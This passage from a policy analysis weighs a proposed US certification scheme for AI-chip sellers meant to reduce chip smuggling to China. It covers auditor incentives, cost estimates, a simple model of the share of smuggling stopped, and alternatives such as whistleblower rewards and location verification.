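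Rehman's complaint about the word "periodic" is partly fair. A yearly inspection on a known date would meet the definition, but so would visits at irregular intervals, which the Secretary could require. Much of the act's value will therefore depend on the rule that the Commerce Department writes. Under the June text, the department would have 270 days to propose the rule and a year to finish it, so chips might not need any of these methods until December 2027.

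Statements by US companies are the weakest method on the list. The amendment accepts them only from companies that keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. A large American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia could meet that condition, but a server maker or reseller that has handed the machines to somebody else could not. The cloud company would still be auditing itself, so BIS should inspect a few of its sites.

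### Who does the audit and who pays for it

BIS could send its own examiners, as bank regulators do, or let sellers hire private auditors. Its February 2026 settlement with Applied Materials over illegal shipments requires the company to conduct the audits itself and make annual certifications to the agency. BIS says the employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

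Letting Applied Materials examine itself is less risky because the company has already paid $252 million, knows that BIS is watching, and could face a new penalty for a false certification. But its audits came after a violation in 2021 and 2022, whereas a certified seller would need audits before anyone suspected it of wrongdoing. A small reseller under less scrutiny would have more freedom to choose an undemanding auditor.

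Government examiners do not depend on the seller for their income, can compare the records of many sellers, and may know from intelligence reports which buyers to ask about. Only the government should run covert tests, since these require false identities and secrecy. However, BIS has few inspectors, and a powerful seller can complain to the agency's political leaders. Private firms could supply many more auditors, including local ones who can read a Malaysian lease or visit a site in Johor the same day.

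A private auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee, which is a reason to be lenient. In the Super Micro case, one of the accused managers allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Banning auditors from owning shares in their clients would not prevent this, because they would still depend on those clients for fees.

BIS could remove much of that incentive by collecting a fee from every certified seller and paying the auditors itself. It would choose each seller's auditor at random, pay a fixed rate and change the auditor every few years. The auditor would send its findings to BIS and the seller at the same time, so the seller could not ask for them to be softened before BIS saw them. Sellers would still bear the cost of the audits, but they would have no influence over which auditor is hired or whether it gets more work.

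BIS would also have to check the auditors. It could repeat one audit in ten, chosen at random after the auditor had submitted its report. An auditor that falsified five reports in a year would then have about a 41% chance of having at least one of them repeated, and one that falsified ten would have a 65% chance. BIS can disqualify the laboratories that test H200 chips. If it had the same power over auditors, it could take away all of a dishonest auditor's work at once, which would cost the auditor far more than any single seller could offer in fees.

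## What certification would cost and how much diversion it could stop

The case for certification depends on how many chips smugglers take to China, what the checks would cost and how much smuggling they would stop. Researchers have estimated the number of smuggled chips, but estimating the cost and effect of the checks requires assumptions because no government has tried such a scheme.

### How many chips reach China

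Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A chip more powerful than the H100 counts as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI combined the results of two methods. For the first, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up about 90% of this. The Megaspeed entry is based on the difference between the number of chips the company imported, at least 136,000, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at the company's sites. Epoch AI discounted the cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them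 up on the assumption that investigators detect about 25% of smuggled computing power, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method is based on sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

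CNAS also reached its estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 mainly by multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor. Its researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, though some were probably fake. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. Its 2024 figure is close to CNAS's, but Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model, so the agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would.

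Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal the value of 64,000 chips. Countries often record the same trade differently, so smuggling may not explain the whole gap.

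Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. In April 2026, it treated Super Micro's and Megaspeed's chips as separate, but prosecutors have since alleged that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers.

### What sellers, customers and BIS would pay

Suppose the seller in the 512-chip Johor example spends $20,000 on checks. This could cover 80 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, $1,000 for company and bank records, $6,000 for a site visit and $5,000 for checks after delivery. The total is 0.08% of the $25.6 million price. For an order of about 100 chips, the smallest that would need full checks, the same work would cost 0.4% of the price.

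Delay could cost much more. If BIS held the Johor order for 20 working days, and the buyer would otherwise have rented out every chip for $2 an hour, the buyer would lose about $690,000 in revenue. It might recover some of this by running the chips for longer, but the chips lose value as newer ones appear. This buyer also needs an export licence, so the two waits could overlap.

Wrongly refusing the order would also be expensive, and the honest buyer would bear most of the harm. A reseller with a 5% profit margin would lose $1.28 million, enough to pay for 64 sets of checks. Nvidia would lose less because, as CNAS points out, demand is strong enough for it to sell the chips to someone else.

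Small resellers would struggle most with fixed costs. A compliance officer, training, databases and an annual audit might cost $250,000 a year. That is 0.25% of sales for a reseller with $100 million in revenue but more than 6% for one with $4 million, which could wipe out its profit.

BIS might need 80 people, including 20 site inspectors, at $250,000 each per year. A central database might cost another $10 million a year, which is a generous estimate compared with the cost of the opioid clearinghouse. The total of $30 million a year is more than half of the $55 million that BIS had for all export enforcement in 2024, but a fee of about 0.014% on Nvidia's annual revenue would cover it.

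The table applies these assumptions to $215.9 billion of sales, Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026.

| Who pays | Assumption | Annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers, for each order | $20,000 per order, with orders of 100 to 512 chips | 170–860 |
| Sellers, fixed costs | $250,000 at each of 500 companies | 125 |
| BIS | 80 staff and a database | 30 |
| Customers | BIS holds one order in ten for 20 working days | 580 |
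| Total | | 905–1,595 |

The total cost is between 0.4% and 0.7% of sales. This estimate is too high because it includes Nvidia products that the scheme would not cover, but it also leaves out costs from other chip designers and wrongly refused orders. If BIS held one order in 50 instead of one in ten, customers would save about $460 million a year. If orders are large, this saving is more than the entire cost of checking them.

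### A simple model of the benefit

The share of smuggling that certification stops can be written as:

share stopped = coverage × detection × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of smuggled chips that pass through at least one sale with full checks. Detection is the share of those chips that the checks keep from smugglers. Displacement is the share of blocked chips that smugglers replace from another source.

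Suppose coverage is 0.7, detection 0.5 and displacement 0.4. Of every 100 chips that smugglers would have obtained, 70 pass through a sale with full checks, and the checks block 35. Smugglers replace 14 of these, so China receives 21 fewer chips, a reduction of 21%. These inputs are illustrations, not measurements. Changing them makes a large difference:

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Displacement | Share stopped |
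|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21% |
| Scheme leaves out sales inside the United States | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Sellers check only documents | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% |
| Smugglers easily find other sources | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Repeated site checks and a central sales record | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 34% |
| All three inputs are poor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |

If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, a 21% reduction would keep about 59,000 chips a year out of China. At the costs in the previous table, certification would cost between $15,000 and $27,000 per chip kept out. With Epoch AI's lowest and highest figures for 2025, the cost per chip could range from $6,000 to $69,000.

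The inputs also affect one another, because better checks give smugglers more reason to look elsewhere. If detection rose from 0.5 to 0.8 but displacement rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the share stopped would be 22%, barely higher than before. The model leaves out people who give up smuggling because they fear getting caught.

### What the evidence suggests about each input

Judging by known cases, certification could cover a large share of diverted chips. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases dominate Epoch AI's list, and both involve very large purchases from major suppliers. But large schemes are easier for investigators to notice, so the undetected trade may consist of smaller orders.

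C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, so most of them probably contained fewer than ten chips. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of much larger contracts. Purchases this small would get only the basic identity and ownership checks unless BIS linked them to a common buyer.

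Epoch AI's 25% figure is a poor estimate of the model's detection rate because it measures how often investigators eventually uncover smuggling, not the share that sellers would block. The shell-company experiment and the government's covert purchases suggest that unsupervised sellers screen buyers poorly, but the failed order for 750 servers shows that checking with the end user can work. A detection rate of 0.5 therefore seems possible with audits and covert tests, but optimistic without them.

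Displacement is the hardest to estimate. Smuggling appears to respond quickly to changes in legal supply. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the United States restricted the H20. Epoch AI adds that grey-market demand seemed to fall after the restriction ended.

Prices and waiting times could provide better evidence. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States and that buyers waited weeks rather than months. If certification made chips harder to smuggle, both the price and the wait should rise. BIS could monitor them before and after the scheme began. A rise would not prove that certification had worked, since demand might also have grown. If neither changed, smugglers would probably have found other suppliers.

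### Shell companies and resellers abroad

A shell company is quick and cheap to set up, but investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS describes how a Malaysian broker hid a buyer in eastern China that wanted about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The broker helped create a Malaysian company with its own website and email address, then rented space in a data centre in case Nvidia inspected the chips. The chips left for China some weeks later. According to Epoch AI, an order of this size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, so neither the paperwork nor a site visit was enough to prevent the diversion.

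Repeated checks would make the same trick more expensive. If the broker had to keep $120 million of chips in Malaysia, the money tied up would cost $1 million a month at 10% annual interest. The broker could rent the chips out to cover this, but would then be running a real cloud business and might have less reason to smuggle.

Checks also stop a larger share of chips when a front company buys repeatedly. Suppose it places three equal orders, each with a 50% chance of exposure, and nobody will supply it once a seller exposes it. On average, the checks stop about 71% of the chips. But the people behind the company can start again with a new one, unless sellers identify the beneficial owner and BIS shares what it knows. Paperwork is therefore most useful for linking a new company to an old one.

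Resellers abroad are harder to supervise and to fine. According to CNAS, BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. The threat of losing access to chips should worry a dealer that wants to stay in business, but not one that plans to make a single large sale and disappear. BIS could require foreign resellers to deposit a bond, which they would lose if chips went missing. A bond large enough to deter a $10 million theft might be more than an honest small dealer could afford, so the bond would have to rise with the size of each order.

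### Rented computing power and Chinese chips

A Chinese developer that cannot buy smuggled chips may rent the same chips abroad. BIS now requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies, but a developer could try to rent smaller amounts from several unrelated data centres. The rules on remote access would have to deal with this, since a chip seller may not know who rents a data centre's chips.

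If buyers switched from smuggling chips to renting them through cloud companies, certification could look more successful than it was, because Epoch AI counts only chips that physically enter China. Its estimate would fall even though Chinese developers had lost little computing power. The United States would still gain something, because a cloud company can cut off a customer. BIS should therefore track rentals as well as missing chips when it judges the scheme.

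Critics also argue that export controls push China to make its own chips. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) says the restrictions have done little to slow Chinese AI, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose January 2025 model came close to OpenAI's results using weaker chips. CNAS replies that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia H800s, which China could import legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

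China would probably pursue self-sufficiency in any case. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that the US decision to allow H200 sales to China does not appear to have changed China's plans. If legal sales of a strong chip did not slow this effort, stopping some smuggling is unlikely to speed it up much.

Chinese chips are also a limited substitute for now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about its output. Huawei might still be able to replace 59,000 smuggled chips a year if it had chips to spare, but buyers would have to accept weaker chips and adapt their software.

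### Legal cover and barriers to entry

A dishonest seller caught supplying a smuggler could defend itself by saying that BIS had approved its procedures, and officials might hesitate to punish a seller they had certified. Customers and suppliers might also stop asking their own questions once they saw the certificate. The TD Bank case shows that a company can have a formal compliance programme and still break the law.

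BIS could reduce the danger by stating that a certificate is no defence to a violation. Certification could also make some cases easier to prove. As CNAS explains, criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones without evidence that the company knew. A Senate subcommittee's staff recommended in December 2024 that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations if they fail to investigate red flags and diversion follows. Under certification, skipping a required site check would itself be an offence, whatever the seller knew about the buyer.

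The scheme could also help large sellers by driving out small ones. The fixed costs estimated above would be trivial for Nvidia but serious for a reseller with $4 million in sales. Fewer resellers would mean less competition and perhaps higher prices. Honest buyers in smaller markets might be left with no supplier.

BIS could avoid some of this by setting its fees as a percentage of sales, offering free training and letting small resellers pay a certified distributor to do their checks. The distributor should then share responsibility for mistakes, or it would have little reason to be careful. BIS should not exempt small resellers altogether, because smugglers would then buy from them. It also should not assume that large sellers are safer, because much of the alleged smuggling involved Super Micro's servers.

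### Whether the controls are worth enforcing

Even a scheme that stopped many smugglers would have little value if the export controls did not matter. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on a hardware-centred view of AI that is now outdated. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter enforcement, Nvidia has said that its commercial chips are no more of a security threat than airliners and pickup trucks.

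Some evidence contradicts the view that hardware no longer matters much. Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing power to train their most advanced models. Buyers also pay for smuggled chips, which they would have little reason to do if hardware mattered little. This evidence suggests that keeping chips out of China makes a difference, though it doesn't prove that the controls justify their cost to American exporters.

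Supporters of enforcement think the government needs better information anyway. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that a Know Your Customer scheme "or something similar" is necessary to enforce existing policy and to learn how people evade it. C4ADS calls for meaningful checks on end users after the sale.

Nvidia has said that illegal trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone, which could be an argument for shared rules. But the chip industry's main trade group has opposed compulsory tracking. Chip companies might accept certification more readily if it brought faster licences, since a quicker decision could be worth far more than the checks cost.

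### Inspectors, whistleblowers and location verification

BIS could spend the money on other measures instead. The table shows how many chips each one would have to keep out of China every year to match certification's lower cost of about $15,000 per chip. The cost of more BIS staff and tools is based on the increase the White House requested for fiscal 2026, from $191 million to $313 million. The other two costs are assumptions.

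| Measure | Annual cost ($ million) | Chips it must keep out | Share of smuggling in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More BIS staff and tools | 122 | 7,900 | 2.8% |
| Location verification | 50 | 3,200 | 1.2% |
| Staff to run a whistleblower programme | 20 | 1,300 | 0.5% |

These are low targets, so each measure could easily stop more smuggling per dollar than certification. However, they mostly find chips after a sale, when it may be too late to recover them or keep them out of China. They would mainly stop the next order and deter other smugglers.

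More inspectors would help most where BIS has almost none, as in Southeast Asia. CNAS calculates that the requested budget increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties for 2,100 H100s a year, which works out at about $58,000 in fines per chip. BIS might collect this from a large server maker, but a shell company has no money to pay it, so the calculation is too optimistic for much of the trade.

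Rewards for whistleblowers look like the best value for public money, because the government pays them out of penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has a similar programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalty. It has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion, an average of about $5 million each. CNAS infers from these payments that the tips helped the agency impose between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

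Rewards also suit cases in which insiders defeat the checks. An employee who watched a manager remove a compliance hold could report it directly to BIS. If a company illegally sold $510 million of servers and paid the maximum penalty of twice their value, the informant could receive at least $102 million. But rewards work only if somebody knows about the scheme and BIS can collect the fine. A salesperson deceived by a front company has nothing to report. The Senate's whistleblower bill could help with or without certification.

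IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system for location verification would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That seems too low for a system that has to cover millions of chips, resist attack and lead to investigations. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial". It finds that location verification would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that the method has serious shortcomings. In a separate cost comparison, CSET finds location verification more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends using it alongside a small number of inspections.

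Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, and that a chip in Singapore could be serving either an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is correct, but the first is less persuasive because regulators need only an occasional reply that shows roughly where a chip is. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that Congress has limited debate on the Chip Security Act by attaching it to the defence bill, and describes the act as an attempt to fix the unintended consequences of earlier controls.

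According to rebuilding.tech, BIS already gives some overseas data centres advance approval only if they can use location data to verify that their chips have stayed in the intended country.

Location verification would also work better with certified sellers. CSET recommends that a single body, such as BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know where every chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. A location signal from Johor is reassuring only if the chip is supposed to be in Johor, and the sellers' transfer reports would show whether it is.
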